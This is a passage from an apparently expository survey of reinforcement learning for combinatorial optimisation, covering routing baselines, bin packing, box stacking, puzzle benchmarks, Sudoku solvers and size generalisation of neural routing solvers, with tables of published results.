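Sym-NCO (2022) compares each tour's length with the average length of tours for rotated and reflected copies of the same map. The shortest possible tour has the same length on every copy.

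Kwon and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their average to the greedy rollout. First, a sampled tour seldom beats the greedy one, so with the rollout nearly every sample counts as a failure. Second, the policy and its frozen copy are closely related, so comparing them will not reveal a weakness they share. The average also needs no extra network or run.

Berto and colleagues compared the four in RL4CO on problems with 50 locations, training each for the same number of steps. Besides the TSP and CVRP, they used three other routing problems. In orienteering, the traveller collects as much prize money as possible within a distance limit. In the prize-collecting TSP, the traveller may skip cities for a penalty. In pickup and delivery, the traveller must collect each parcel before delivering it. The table gives the optimality gaps.

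| Baseline | TSP | CVRP | Orienteering | Prize-collecting TSP | Pickup and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic (A2C) | 2.22% | 7.09% | 8.64% | 14.96% | 10.02% |
| Greedy rollout | 1.41% | 5.30% | 4.40% | 2.46% | 9.88% |
| Starting cities (POMO) | 0.89% | 3.99% | 14.26% | 11.61% | 10.64% |
| Rotations (Sym-NCO) | 0.47% | 4.61% | 3.09% | 2.12% | 7.73% |

Berto and colleagues say the critic did poorly because it has to predict the length of a tour from the map alone, which amounts to solving the instance in one shot. The greedy rollout avoids this by building a tour. They also found that critics did worse than rollouts on a chip-design problem.

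POMO's collapse on orienteering has a different cause. In the TSP, all cities are equally good places to start. In orienteering, the distance limit means that the best trip leaves out some places, but POMO still starts a trip at each of them. A trip that starts at a remote place with a small prize scores badly even if every later choice is the best one available, and comparing it with the average pushes the policy away from those choices. These pushes cancel out over many samples, but they add the kind of noise that a baseline is meant to remove. The same reasoning applies to the prize-collecting TSP, but it doesn't fully explain the table. In vehicle routing, only the customers at either end of a route are good first stops, yet POMO still had the smallest gap there.

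Sym-NCO imposes no constraints on the policy and has the smallest gap on four of the five problems, but it needs problems with coordinates that can be rotated. It therefore doesn't apply to job-shop scheduling, or to routing where the distance from A to B differs from the distance back. The methods build different numbers of tours per step, so the same number of training steps can take different amounts of computation. *Rethinking Constraint Awareness for Efficient State Embedding of Neural Routing Solver* describes POMO's baseline as the one that existing solvers generally use.

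### Search at test time

A trained policy can produce one tour by greedy decoding, but researchers usually generate many and keep the shortest, most simply by sampling from the policy's probabilities. Most sampled tours are worse than the greedy one, but hundreds of samples often include a better one. In RL4CO's flexible job-shop problem, where an operation can run on any of several machines, taking the best of 128 samples reduced the gap from 4.8% to 1.8% with the same network. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities controls how much the samples vary, and discarding the least probable actions avoids erratic samples.

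Kwon and colleagues instead decode greedily from every starting city, and found that N greedy tours usually beat N sampled ones. They also solve each map in all eight orientations, as Bi, Cao and colleagues later did, because the network may choose differently when the coordinates change. Berto and colleagues likewise found that solving reoriented copies improved solutions more per attempt than ordinary sampling did. With 800 greedy tours for each 100-city map, POMO reached a gap of 0.14% in 2020. Research has since turned mostly to larger and more varied instances, because there was little left to gain at that size.

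Active search continues training the policy on the single test instance being solved. Bello and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and the RL4CO library now includes both their version and a more efficient one. Active search can improve the answer considerably, but training on every instance takes time, which removes much of the advantage of a ready-made policy.

A published optimality gap depends on both the policy and the search procedure. When Kwon and colleagues compared training methods, they also tested their network with a single greedy tour from a random city, because choosing the best of many tours would have favoured POMO. Search also makes the test less informative about planning, since a policy that tries 800 tours can make a bad early choice in most of them and still score well.

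### One-dimensional packing

Most of the research is on routing policies, and most learned packing methods deal with boxes in two or three dimensions. Existing methods are harder to improve on for the bin-packing problem from the first section, where items have only a size, because sorting the items and putting each into the first bin with room already works very well.

Aydın (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing*, addresses offline bin packing, in which the solver knows all the items from the start. Each item begins in its own bin, and an action merges two bins whose contents fit together. With bins of size 10 and items of size 4, 5, 5 and 6, merging the 4 with a 5 leaves three bins, holding 9, 5 and 6, and no two of these can be merged. Merging the 4 with the 6 and the two 5s with each other leaves two bins. The agent gets a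 reward of 1 per merge. Each merge reduces the number of bins by one, so maximising the return minimises the final number of bins.

Aydın trained the policy on 50-item instances and tested it on 1,615 instances from the BPPLIB library, using a small search at test time. The genetic algorithm in the table keeps a population of packings and recombines whole bins, running for up to two seconds per instance.

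| Method | Mean gap | Mean gap on triplets | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, then first bin with room | 2.66% | 14.69% | 795 |
| Learned policy | 2.31% | 11.88% | 729 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.51% | 4.06% | 1,243 |

Triplets are instances whose best packing fills every bin exactly with three items, so a rule that packs the largest items first tends to miss it. The policy's largest gains over the rule were on these instances. On easy instances, where the rule is already optimal, the policy sometimes used one bin too many. It therefore has a smaller average gap than the rule but finds fewer optimal solutions. On average, the genetic algorithm did much better than both.

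In a side experiment, Aydın added a reward for filling bins tightly. It reduced the gap on triplets to 10.47% but raised the overall gap to 3.81%, worse than the simple rule. The added reward favours an immediate tight fit, which helps only on some kinds of instance. In another side experiment, Aydın compared learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy, did best. DQN and SARSA, which learn the value of each action instead of a policy, did much worse. In a survey, Mazyavkina, Sviridov and colleagues (2020) presented value-based and policy-based methods as the two broad families. Routing research has since relied mainly on policy-based methods.

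PPO's success with a critic seems to contradict the RL4CO results, but the packing agent receives a reward at every merge, and its critic only has to estimate how many more merges are possible. That may be easier than estimating the length of a tour. The evidence is thin, because Aydın trained each model once and selected the algorithm on 20 instances, where PPO only matched the simple rule at 26.2 bins.

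In online bin packing, each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. A classic rule, Best Fit, puts it where it leaves the least space. *ORL* (2019), an early set of benchmarks for problems of this kind, cites a proof that Best Fit never needs more than about 1.7 times the optimal number of bins. A learned policy can do better by exploiting which sizes are common. If 4s and 6s arrive equally often and bins have size 10, Best Fit puts two 4s together and wastes the remaining 2, while a learned policy can keep each 4 in its own bin to leave room for a 6. Older algorithms also exploit the size distribution, by estimating it and planning with a linear programme.

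### Competing with one's own past scores

Programs such as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against themselves, so they always had an opponent of their own strength. Packing has no opponent, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) compares each new score with the agent's own recent scores instead.

The task was to pack a set of rectangles or boxes into the smallest possible enclosing one. The score is the perimeter (or surface area, for boxes) of an ideal square or cube that the items would fill exactly, divided by that of the enclosing shape. For example, rectangles with a total area of 100 packed into a 10 × 11 space score 20/21, or 0.95. The program keeps the last 250 scores and uses their 75th percentile as a threshold. A new packing earns +1 if it scores above the threshold and −1 if it scores below, with ties decided at random, except that a perfect packing always earns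 +1. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a packing that once earned +1 may later earn −1.

Ranking also enlarges small differences: a value network has trouble distinguishing raw scores of 0.95 and 1, but ranking can turn them into −1 and +1. On ten items, the agent learned faster and reached better final results with ranked rewards than with raw ones. The 75% threshold worked best there, while 50% worked better on larger sets. Combined with a tree search of 300 simulations per move, the method also beat a hand-written heuristic and plain tree search. The commercial solver Gurobi found optimal packings of ten items, but with more items it sometimes failed to find any valid packing within five minutes.

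The weakness is that the threshold mixes different instances, so a poor score on an exceptionally hard instance earns −1 even if the agent played it well. Laterre and colleagues tried repeating the same instance to make the scores comparable, but this did not help, probably because their generated instances were all about equally hard. The problem may be more serious on BPPLIB, where instances vary more. Aydın quotes another team's results for a ranked-reward search, with a gap of 0.00% on one family of instances and about 39% on another where the simple rule is within 1.4%. This is suggestive at best, because the large gap could also come from how that team trained the method.

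### Stacking boxes that can fall

Three-dimensional packing gives a policy more to learn, because the shape of the free space matters as well as its volume. *Online 3D Bin Packing with Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave the network a height map of the container, a grid of the stack's height at each point. In *Attend2Pack*, Zhang, Zi and Ge (2021) used attention and split the large choice of box, orientation and position into smaller ones. Later work has focused more on keeping the stack stable. *One4Many-StablePacker* (2025), for example, requires the centre of each box to lie above the area that supports it, and limits the weight on top of each box to what it can bear.

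In *RoboBPP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested twelve online methods on box sizes from three industries. They first checked geometry only, then added gravity and collisions, and finally simulated a robot arm that carries out each placement. The table gives overall scores, averaged across the three industries, for three learned methods and a simple rule, deep-bottom-left, which puts each box in the lowest and leftmost position available.

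| Method | Geometry only | With physics | With robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCT (learned) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| AR2L (learned) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| TAP-Net++ (learned) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Deep-bottom-left (rule) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The best learned method was clearly ahead on pure geometry, but the simple rule had the highest average in the most realistic setting. The scores combine space used with stability, speed and other measures, and Wang and colleagues scale each measure between the best and worst of the twelve methods. A different selection of methods or weights could therefore reverse the rule's small lead of 0.77 to 0.75, but any learned packer ought to beat a rule that needs no training.

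Most learned packers treat stability as a hard mask, so a placement is either allowed or forbidden. *SHORE* (Shi and Fey, 2026) instead estimates the probability that the stack will hold and multiplies it by the return expected if it does. A placement with a 95% chance of holding and an expected fill of 60% then scores 57%, which beats a perfectly safe placement with an expected fill of 50%. To train the estimate, *SHORE* simulates the agent's chosen placement and up to eight alternatives at each step. A simple geometric check still excludes placements where the box doesn't fit or has too little support.

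Shi and Fey tested SHORE on sequences of 60 boxes in 12 shapes, which would fill 86.6% of the container if they all went in. SHORE filled 73.4%, against 58.8% for GOPT, a strong earlier method. GOPT has to take the boxes in the order they arrive and can't turn them, while SHORE chooses among five waiting boxes in six orientations. When Shi and Fey gave GOPT the same choices, it filled 71.5%, so those choices account for 12.7 of the 14.6 points between the two methods. On an easier set of boxes, this extended GOPT filled more than SHORE, 68.3% against 65.7%.

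The stability estimate mainly saved training time. The learner reached 73% after about 400,000 steps with it and about a million without it. SHORE also has a higher risk of collapse. Its collapse rate of 1.03% per placement implies that about half of all 60-box sequences end in a collapse, compared with about a quarter for the original GOPT. Under Shi and Fey's reward, an agent that causes a collapse loses only the volume it could still have packed, but a warehouse would probably consider a heap of fallen boxes a greater loss.

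### Where reinforcement learning has lost ground

The attention model for routing takes little compute to train because its decoder is light, but the light decoder also limits it. The encoder computes each city's vector once, at the start, so late in the tour the vectors still reflect the full map, including cities already visited. Newer designs such as BQ and LEHD (both 2023) move the computation into the decoder, which reprocesses the remaining cities at every step. Ba and colleagues report that such policies generalise better and typically rely on supervised learning.

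Re-encoding the remaining cities at every step is hard to combine with REINFORCE, mostly because of memory. A transformer layer compares every city with every other, which takes about n² attention weights for n cities. Re-encoding at every step takes about n³/3 over a whole tour. For a thousand cities, that is 333 million weights per layer and instance instead of one million. REINFORCE normally has to keep all of them until the tour is complete, because the return that multiplies every step's gradient is not known before then. *Learning to Solve the Min-Max Mixed-Shelves Picker-Routing Problem* (2025) concludes that REINFORCE prohibits re-encoding at each step. That is slightly too strong, since a program could build the tour first and then recompute its steps in small batches, but this takes extra computation. Supervised learning avoids the problem because each step of a solved tour is a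 separate example, in which the network receives the cities still to visit and has to predict the next one.

*Learning with Foresight* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning needs many samples, particularly on large instances, because the reward comes late and carries little information. But it also criticises supervised training because the network practises only on correct partial tours. At test time, its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. A policy that imitates a solver is also unlikely to surpass it.

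Self-improved training removes the need for a solver. In one version, from *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (2023), the network first learns the TSP by reinforcement learning. It then solves 200,000 instances of 100 cities, improves each tour by repeatedly rebuilding random stretches of it, and trains on the improved tours with supervised learning. The resulting policy outperformed BQ, especially on larger instances, although BQ had learned from a solver's tours. *Self-Improved Learning for Scalable Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to train directly on large instances, and tested the policy on instances with up to 100,000 locations.

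It is debatable whether this counts against reinforcement learning, because the network still learns from its own attempts and the only outside information is which solution is shorter. These methods do give up the policy gradient over whole episodes. Learning without a solver's answers is slower on harder problems. In *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a self-improving network needed about 2,200 rounds of training on the TSP and about 2,700 on vehicle routing. One variant was quicker than supervised learning on the TSP but slower on vehicle routing.

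Preference methods learn which of two sampled solutions is better, but not by how much. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, observe that reward signals fade as a policy improves. If two sampled tours have lengths of 7.80 and 7.81, each differs from their average by only 0.005, so REINFORCE hardly changes the policy. A preference method uses only the fact that the first tour is better, so its signal doesn't fade. Unlike Ranked Reward, it compares solutions to the same instance, so differences in difficulty between instances don't matter. *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) combines preference learning with supervised learning for the early part of training, and uses a simple local search to produce the better solution in each pair.

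Reinforcement learning keeps its advantage where good solutions to train on are hard to obtain. Training one network on dozens of routing variants would otherwise require a strong solver for each, which helps explain why SPACE still uses REINFORCE. Researchers have also reduced the computation that long episodes need. In *Learning to Reduce Search Space for Generalizable Neural Routing Solver* (2025), a small model shortens the list of candidate cities at each step, a larger one chooses among them, and REINFORCE trains both with the same reward.

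Another rival approach uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a table of how likely each link is to belong to a good tour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyCO* that when a policy builds a solution step by step, doubling the number of steps more than doubles the error, because each mistake makes the next more likely. A diffusion model avoids this but has difficulty producing a large solution from scratch. HyCO therefore has a policy trained by reinforcement learning build the first part of a tour, and switches to the diffusion model when the policy becomes uncertain or the two models disagree. The combination did better than either model alone on the TSP, orienteering and a graph problem. The accompanying proof assumes the error growth rates instead of deriving them for actual networks. Compounding errors also affect supervised policies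 that build solutions step by step, because the errors come from that method of construction.

Diffusion solvers usually learn from solved tours, which are scarce for large instances. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026) trains a model first on solved instances, then with reinforcement learning at the target size, where it needs no solutions. The reward is based on a route's length after a round of 2-opt improvements, so the model learns to produce routes that are easy to repair. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples a group of routes for each instance and compares each route with the rest of its group, much as POMO compares routes that start from different cities.

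## Training agents on logic puzzles

A routing policy can learn from its first random tour, because every complete tour has a length and the next one may be shorter. A Sudoku agent may receive no reward for a half-right grid, so it has to solve a puzzle by chance before it has anything to learn from. The 4×4 grid in the first section has eight blanks, and filling each with a random digit from 1 to 4 solves it once in 4⁸ = 65,536 tries on average. With ten blanks, the average rises to 1,048,576 tries, and with 50 blanks on a 9×9 grid it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

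When an agent is rewarded only for solving the puzzle, every attempt before the first success has the same return. REINFORCE weights each step's gradient by the return minus the baseline, so if both are always 0, the gradient is 0 and does not change the policy.

### The PUZZLES experiments

In 2024, Estermann and colleagues tested eight standard algorithms on the 40 puzzles in the PUZZLES benchmark, using about 10,000 GPU hours. The agent moves a cursor around the grid with direction keys and presses another key to change the selected cell. It gets a positive reward for solving the puzzle and a negative one for failing irreversibly, which is possible in only a few puzzles. Episodes that reached 10,000 steps ended with a reward of 0. Because an agent that never earns a reward can't improve, most of the puzzles were the smallest and easiest versions available.

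Besides PPO, A2C and DQN from the previous section, the algorithms included QR-DQN (a variant of DQN) and a version of PPO with memory. TRPO limits the size of each update, as PPO does. MuZero and DreamerV3 learn to predict the effects of actions. MuZero uses the predictions to search ahead, and DreamerV3 uses them to train on simulated episodes. The last column gives the number of puzzles each method solved within an upper estimate of the steps an optimal policy needs.

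| Method | Instances solved | Average steps when solved | Puzzles within the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 71.2% | 1,984 | not reported |
| TRPO | 70.8% | 1,773 | 11 |
| DQN | 70.2% | 1,999 | 5 |
| DreamerV3 | 62.7% | 1,334 | 14 |
| PPO | 61.6% | 1,604 | 8 |
| PPO with memory | 61.1% | 2,342 | 2 |
| QR-DQN | 56.0% | 2,754 | 2 |
| A2C | 54.8% | 2,743 | 3 |
| MuZero | 16.0% | 1,808 | 5 |

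Random play solved more instances than any of the trained agents. In Cube, where the player rolls a cube over a grid to pick up coloured squares, random play solved 66.9% of instances and DreamerV3 solved 22.5%. The puzzles are so small that 10,000 random steps often reach a solution, whereas a trained policy can get stuck in a loop. On some puzzles, however, training reduced the number of steps needed. In Dominosa, where the player tiles a rectangle with dominoes, random play took 1,980 steps and DreamerV3 took 11.

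DreamerV3 took 1,334 steps, compared with an average estimate of 217 for an optimal policy, but that estimate allows more steps than necessary. For a 4×4 Sudoku, the estimate is 144 steps, which allows eight cursor moves and one digit entry for each of the 16 cells. For the sliding-tile puzzle Fifteen on a 2×2 board, the estimate is 256 steps, although random play needs only 54.

Neither random play nor any of the algorithms solved Loopy, Pearl, Pegs, Unruly or Solo (Tatham's name for Sudoku, played here on a 4×4 grid). The success rates in the table exclude these five puzzles. They also seem to exclude any other puzzle that a given algorithm never solved, which makes PPO look better, because it failed completely on three more.

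Even an agent that finds solutions may learn little from them. Estermann and colleagues mostly kept the default settings of a standard software library, whose usual discount factor is 0.99. At that rate, a reward 2,000 steps away shrinks to about two billionths of its original value, so a chance success teaches the agent mainly about the last few hundred steps before it.

They also trained agents on larger versions of three puzzles, chosen because random play could still solve at least 10% of instances. In Netslide the player slides rows and columns of tiles to reconnect a network, in Same Game the player clears groups of matching squares, and in Untangle the player moves points until no lines cross.

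| Puzzle | Size | Random play | PPO | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netslide | 2×3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 3×3 | 11.0% | 9.2% | 22.4% |
| Same Game | 2×3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 5×5 | 32.1% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| Untangle | 4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 6 points | 96.9% | 96.2% | 82.0% |

PPO's success rate on Netslide fell from 100% to 9.2% when the board grew from six tiles to nine. Six tiles have at most 720 arrangements and nine have at most 362,880, so the reward becomes much rarer. Of PPO and DreamerV3, only DreamerV3 beat random play on the larger board, and its successful episodes went from 12 steps to about 3,600. Part of PPO's drop may come from a change in input. Its 100% on the small board seems to come from runs with pixel input, while the larger board used symbolic input, for which the detailed results give only 41.6% on the small board.

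### Masks, pixels and early stopping

The action mask in PUZZLES removes only actions that have no effect, such as moving the cursor right when it is already at the right-hand edge. The mask raised the share of instances PPO solved from 61.6% to 81.2% and shortened its successful episodes from 1,604 steps to 814. PPO solved 21 puzzles within the estimated number of steps for an optimal policy, up from eight. The masked runs left out the three larger settings in the table above, but without those settings the unmasked average is still only about 63%. With fewer wasted moves, an untrained agent reaches a solution more often, so it gets more rewards to learn from. The mask also made Pegs learnable, with 34.9% of instances solved.

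A mask that enforces the puzzle's rules may leave the agent nothing to work out. In the 4×4 Sudoku from the first section, a mask that allows only digits not already in the same row, column or box leaves exactly one digit for each of the eight blanks, so random play solves the puzzle every time. In harder puzzles, several digits may be allowed, and the agent still has to choose. A success rate on Sudoku is therefore hard to interpret without the score of random play under the same mask. Bonnet and colleagues make this comparison in Jumanji. Their A2C agents generally did better than masked random play, but in most environments they fell short of the best possible score.

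PPO without a mask solved 82.8% of instances from pixels and 61.6% from symbolic descriptions, although Estermann and colleagues expected pixels to be harder because the agent first has to learn what the image means. The pixel agent probably did better because it learned less and stayed closer to random play. On Palisade, a puzzle about dividing a grid into equal areas, it solved 99.9% of instances in 1,412 steps, almost the same as random play. The symbolic agent took 939 steps but solved only 82.0%. With masks, success rates were about equal, at 79.2% from pixels and 81.2% from symbols, and the symbolic agent was faster.

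In another experiment, they ended an episode once the agent had visited the same state more than ten times, so that training didn't waste steps on loops. They tested this with DreamerV3 on ten puzzles at the easiest level meant for people. When episodes could last 100,000 steps, early stopping raised the average success rate from 25.2% to 31.6%. With a limit of 10,000 steps, it made no real difference (26.8% without and 26.1% with). About half of the gain at the longer limit came from one puzzle, Sixteen, where success rose from 23.5% to 57.0%. At the shorter limit, early stopping cut success on Sixteen from 25.5% to 2.9%, so the average gain is weak evidence that early stopping helps.

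### Rewards for progress

When rewards are rare, the obvious remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer to the solution. Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025) did this for six of the PUZZLES games in *Beyond Interpolation*. They counted the cells that matched the solution and rewarded the agent only when that count exceeded its previous best, as with the improvement policies for routing.

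An agent filling the eight blanks of the small Sudoku would then be rewarded for each correct digit. If it guessed at random, it would have a one-in-four chance of a reward at each blank, instead of a one-in-65,536 chance of a single reward for getting all eight right.

Their network treats the puzzle as a graph, with a node for each cell and links between neighbours. All the cells choose their actions at once, so there is no cursor. They trained it with PPO. Agents rewarded only at the end learned no reasonable policy, but those rewarded for progress solved 68.8% of 4×4 Loopy puzzles and 83.7% of 6×6 Unruly puzzles. No algorithm had solved either in 2024. The success rate on Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees, was 99.7% on a 5×5 grid, compared with 45.0% for the best earlier agent on a 4×4 grid.

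The network, the actions and the reward all changed between the two studies, so the reward alone can't explain these gains. The researchers' own comparison, which changed only the reward, does show that it was necessary. However, the program needs the solution to calculate this reward, so the agent receives much the same information as in supervised learning and no longer has the advantage of learning without solved examples.

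A reward based only on the rules doesn't need the solution, but it can reward mistakes. Suppose the first blank in a Sudoku row could hold 2 or 3 and the second could only hold 2. An agent that earns a point for each digit that breaks no rule gets one for putting 2 in the first blank, which leaves nothing that fits in the second. If it can't erase the 2, it is in a dead end. Grillo and colleagues also tested a variant of their reward that ignores cells involved in a visible violation, and at the training size it did about as well. But this variant still checks cells against the solution, and they deliberately chose puzzles that have no dead ends. Their results therefore don't show how a reward based only on the rules would work in Sokoban, where a mistake can be permanent.

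A distance-based reward misled the *Atlas Shrank* agents in PuzzleJAX in the same way, and they stayed below the exit. Earle and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better in games with short solutions and few possible positions. They also tried expert iteration, in which a search explores positions using the distance to the goal, a network learns the smallest distance the search reached from each position, and the next search uses the network's predictions. In principle this corrects a misleading reward, because a position near the exit scores badly if the search gets no closer from there. Expert iteration looked promising across the games, but on *Atlas Shrank* it did worse than the same search without a network.

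### Learning backwards from a solved cube

Rubik's Cube has the same rare reward, but the solved position is known in advance. DeepCubeA, the 2019 system mentioned earlier, makes use of this by training on cubes scrambled from the solved state. Its network estimates the number of turns left, J(s), and training moves each estimate towards

J(s) = 1 + the smallest J among the positions one turn away,

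with J = 0 for the solved cube. Positions one turn from solved soon get an estimate of 1, then those two turns away get 2, and correct estimates spread outwards. The agent never has to solve a fully scrambled cube by luck. This is reinforcement learning, although the finished system also relies on a search.

That search is weighted A*, as *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) explains. It explores positions in order of turns used plus w times the estimated turns left, with w greater than 1. Suppose one position has used 8 turns and seems to need 8 more, and another has used 12 and seems to need 5. With w = 1 the search explores the first position earlier (16 against 17), but with w = 2 it explores the second earlier (22 against 24). The search therefore favours positions that look nearly solved, which finds a solution sooner but usually not the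 shortest one. The paper also uses reinforcement learning, without any solved examples, to train an estimate that is meant never to exceed the true distance. With such an estimate, ordinary A* (w = 1) finds a shortest solution.

Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, solved the Rubik's Cube without a search. They trained a network on recorded sequences of moves, with no trial and error, to give similar vectors to positions that occur close together in time. To solve a cube, the program tries each possible turn and takes the one that leads to the position whose vector is nearest to that of the solved cube. It solved every test cube within 6,000 moves, but took about 400 on average, although no position needs more than 26 quarter turns.

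An earlier version of this training failed on puzzles such as Sokoban, because the network could tell whether two positions came from the same sequence just by comparing the walls. Ziarko and colleagues fixed this by also training it to distinguish between positions far apart in the same sequence. Without a search, the method also solved nearly all instances of three other puzzles but still did badly on Sokoban, probably because of dead ends.

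### Sudoku from solved examples

The best learned Sudoku solvers use supervised training. They are usually tested on Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 hard 9×9 training puzzles, each with 1,000 rearranged copies, and about 423,000 test puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. In 2025 the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters, solved 55.0%. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reached 87.4% in *Less is More* with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler network with 5 million parameters.

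TRM fills in the whole grid at once and then revises it, keeping a current answer and a scratch memory. In each round, the same two-layer network runs three cycles, each with six updates to the memory and one to the answer. There are up to 16 rounds, and after each one the training program compares the answer with the solution cell by cell. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) suggests that these repeated corrections are a main reason why such networks do well on this test. Unlike an agent that can't erase, the network can correct an early wrong digit in any cell in a later round.

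HRM used reinforcement learning only to decide when to stop work on one training puzzle and start the next. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced this with a simple prediction of whether the current answer was correct, and accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.4%.

These networks can easily memorise their 1,000 training puzzles. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found that TRM's accuracy on new puzzles peaked at 88.3% and then fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. Their own version averages the network's outputs over many steps and takes the answer only from the slowest-changing averages. It solved 91.2% of new puzzles at the end of training, and 96.7% when run for 64 rounds instead of 16. Without the averaging, it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones. They also list a rival, based on a diffusion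 model, that reached 99.90%.

Supervised networks solve hard 9×9 Sudoku grids, while the agents in PUZZLES couldn't solve a 4×4 one. But the supervised networks had much more information to learn from. Each solved example gives a network the right digit for all 81 cells, while an agent with a final reward learns only whether its whole grid was correct. Even with supervised training, some puzzles remain hard. Glass and colleagues' network solved 97.9% of 10×10 Light Up puzzles, which involve placing lamps, but only 50.3% of 10×10 Sudokus.

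## Performance on larger and differently distributed instances

Researchers trained and tested the best Sudoku networks on grids of one size. Routing networks generally accept any number of cities, so researchers can train one on small maps, usually with 50 or 100 cities scattered uniformly over a square, and then run it unchanged on bigger or real maps. Size generalisation is performance on instances larger than those seen in training. Real maps also introduce distribution shift, a difference between the training and test distributions, for example because real cities form clusters.

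If the optimality gap stays the same as the maps grow, the policy has learned a rule that doesn't depend on size. That rule may still be poor, such as always going to the nearest unvisited city. A growing gap is harder to interpret, because the network may have fitted the distances typical of 100-city maps, or the larger maps may have a different layout. Some networks run out of memory on larger maps, which doesn't show what they learned.

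### Library instances with up to 100,000 cities

In 2026 Ba and colleagues tested 17 learned solvers on 228 TSP instances, including maps of whole countries and layouts of computer chips, and on 110 vehicle routing instances, which were set X plus ten larger ones. They used the weights each solver's developers had published after training on uniform maps, with greedy decoding and no further training. They counted an instance as unsolved if a solver ran out of memory, needed more than ten hours or returned a solution more than twice as long as the best known one.

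The first table gives average gaps on the TSP. Where a solver failed on some instances, the number it solved is in brackets. Random insertion takes the cities in random order and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least. DRHG and NeuOpt are improvement policies, and the other learned solvers are constructive.

| Solver | Training | Under 1,000 cities (69 instances) | 1,000 to 9,999 (109) | 10,000 to 100,000 (50) | All solved instances |
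|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | None | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Random insertion | None | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% | 14.12% |
| Nearest neighbour | None | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% | 25.88% |
| L2R | Reinforcement | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% | 8.06% |
| INViT | Reinforcement | 7.93% | 12.08% | 11.52% (42) | 10.67% (220) |
| ICAM | Reinforcement | 6.53% | 16.62% | 21.34% (19) | 13.54% (197) |
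| NeuOpt | Reinforcement | 19.90% (46) | None solved | None solved | 19.90% (46) |
| LEHD, greedy | Supervised | 4.85% | 20.13% (106) | 49.35% (11) | 16.19% (186) |
| DRHG | Supervised | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% | 1.71% |

Among the tour-building policies in the table, LEHD had the smallest gap on the small instances and the largest on the big ones, where its tours were worse than the nearest-neighbour rule's. Its 49.35% gap covers only the 11 of 50 instances it could solve. These were probably among the smaller ones in the group, because longer tours need more memory, so the gap over all 50 may be larger.

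L2R, whose small model shortlists cities for a larger one, was the only tour-building policy to solve every instance of both problems. Its gap hardly changed between the middle and the largest group, so it seems to have learned a rule that works at any size. L2R also did better than random insertion throughout, but in the largest group it took 153 seconds per instance, compared with about 9 for random insertion.

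DRHG came closest to the conventional solver, LKH-3, but on the small instances it took an average of 770 seconds to reach a 0.10% gap, while LKH-3 found its best tour in about 8 seconds.

We can't tell from the table whether reinforcement learning or supervised learning generalises better, because the networks differ too. L2R and INViT consider only nearby cities at each step, while LEHD considers all the remaining ones.

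Vehicle routing gave a different ranking. ReLD, in this second table, is a 2025 policy that strengthens the light decoder of the attention model.

| Solver | Training | Under 1,000 customers (99 instances) | 1,000 to 9,999 (5) | 10,000 or more (6) | All solved instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-II | None | 0.57% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 0.68% |
| HGS | None | 0.29% | 3.59% | 7.86% | 0.85% |
| Nearest neighbour | None | 21.17% | 15.18% | 11.80% | 20.39% |
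| ReLD | Reinforcement | 4.10% | 10.22% | 11.27% (3) | 4.58% (107) |
| ICAM | Reinforcement | 5.00% | 11.69% | None solved | 5.32% (104) |
| L2R | Reinforcement | 8.16% | 11.62% | 11.08% | 8.48% |
| DRHG | Supervised | 11.11% | 17.95% | 16.95% | 11.74% |
| LEHD, greedy | Supervised | 11.25% (98) | 19.22% | 32.80% (2) | 12.04% (105) |

DRHG lost to the nearest-neighbour rule on all instances with 1,000 customers or more, and L2R barely beat the rule on the six largest. This doesn't show in the overall averages because 99 of the 110 instances are in the smallest size group. Nearest neighbour's gap falls as the instances grow, but the two larger groups contain only 11 instances, so this may reflect their particular layouts and loads.

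Networks can also overfit to large instances. SIL, a self-improving policy, has versions trained on instances with 1,000 to 100,000 locations. The vehicle routing version trained on 50,000 customers had a gap of 10.81% on the six largest instances. It solved only 65 of the 99 instances with fewer than 1,000 customers, with an average gap of 40.04%. On the TSP, the version trained on 1,000 cities had a gap of 6.07% on the small instances and 20.71% on the largest group. The version trained on 100,000 cities had gaps of 8.64% and 11.11% on the same groups.

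### Separating size from layout

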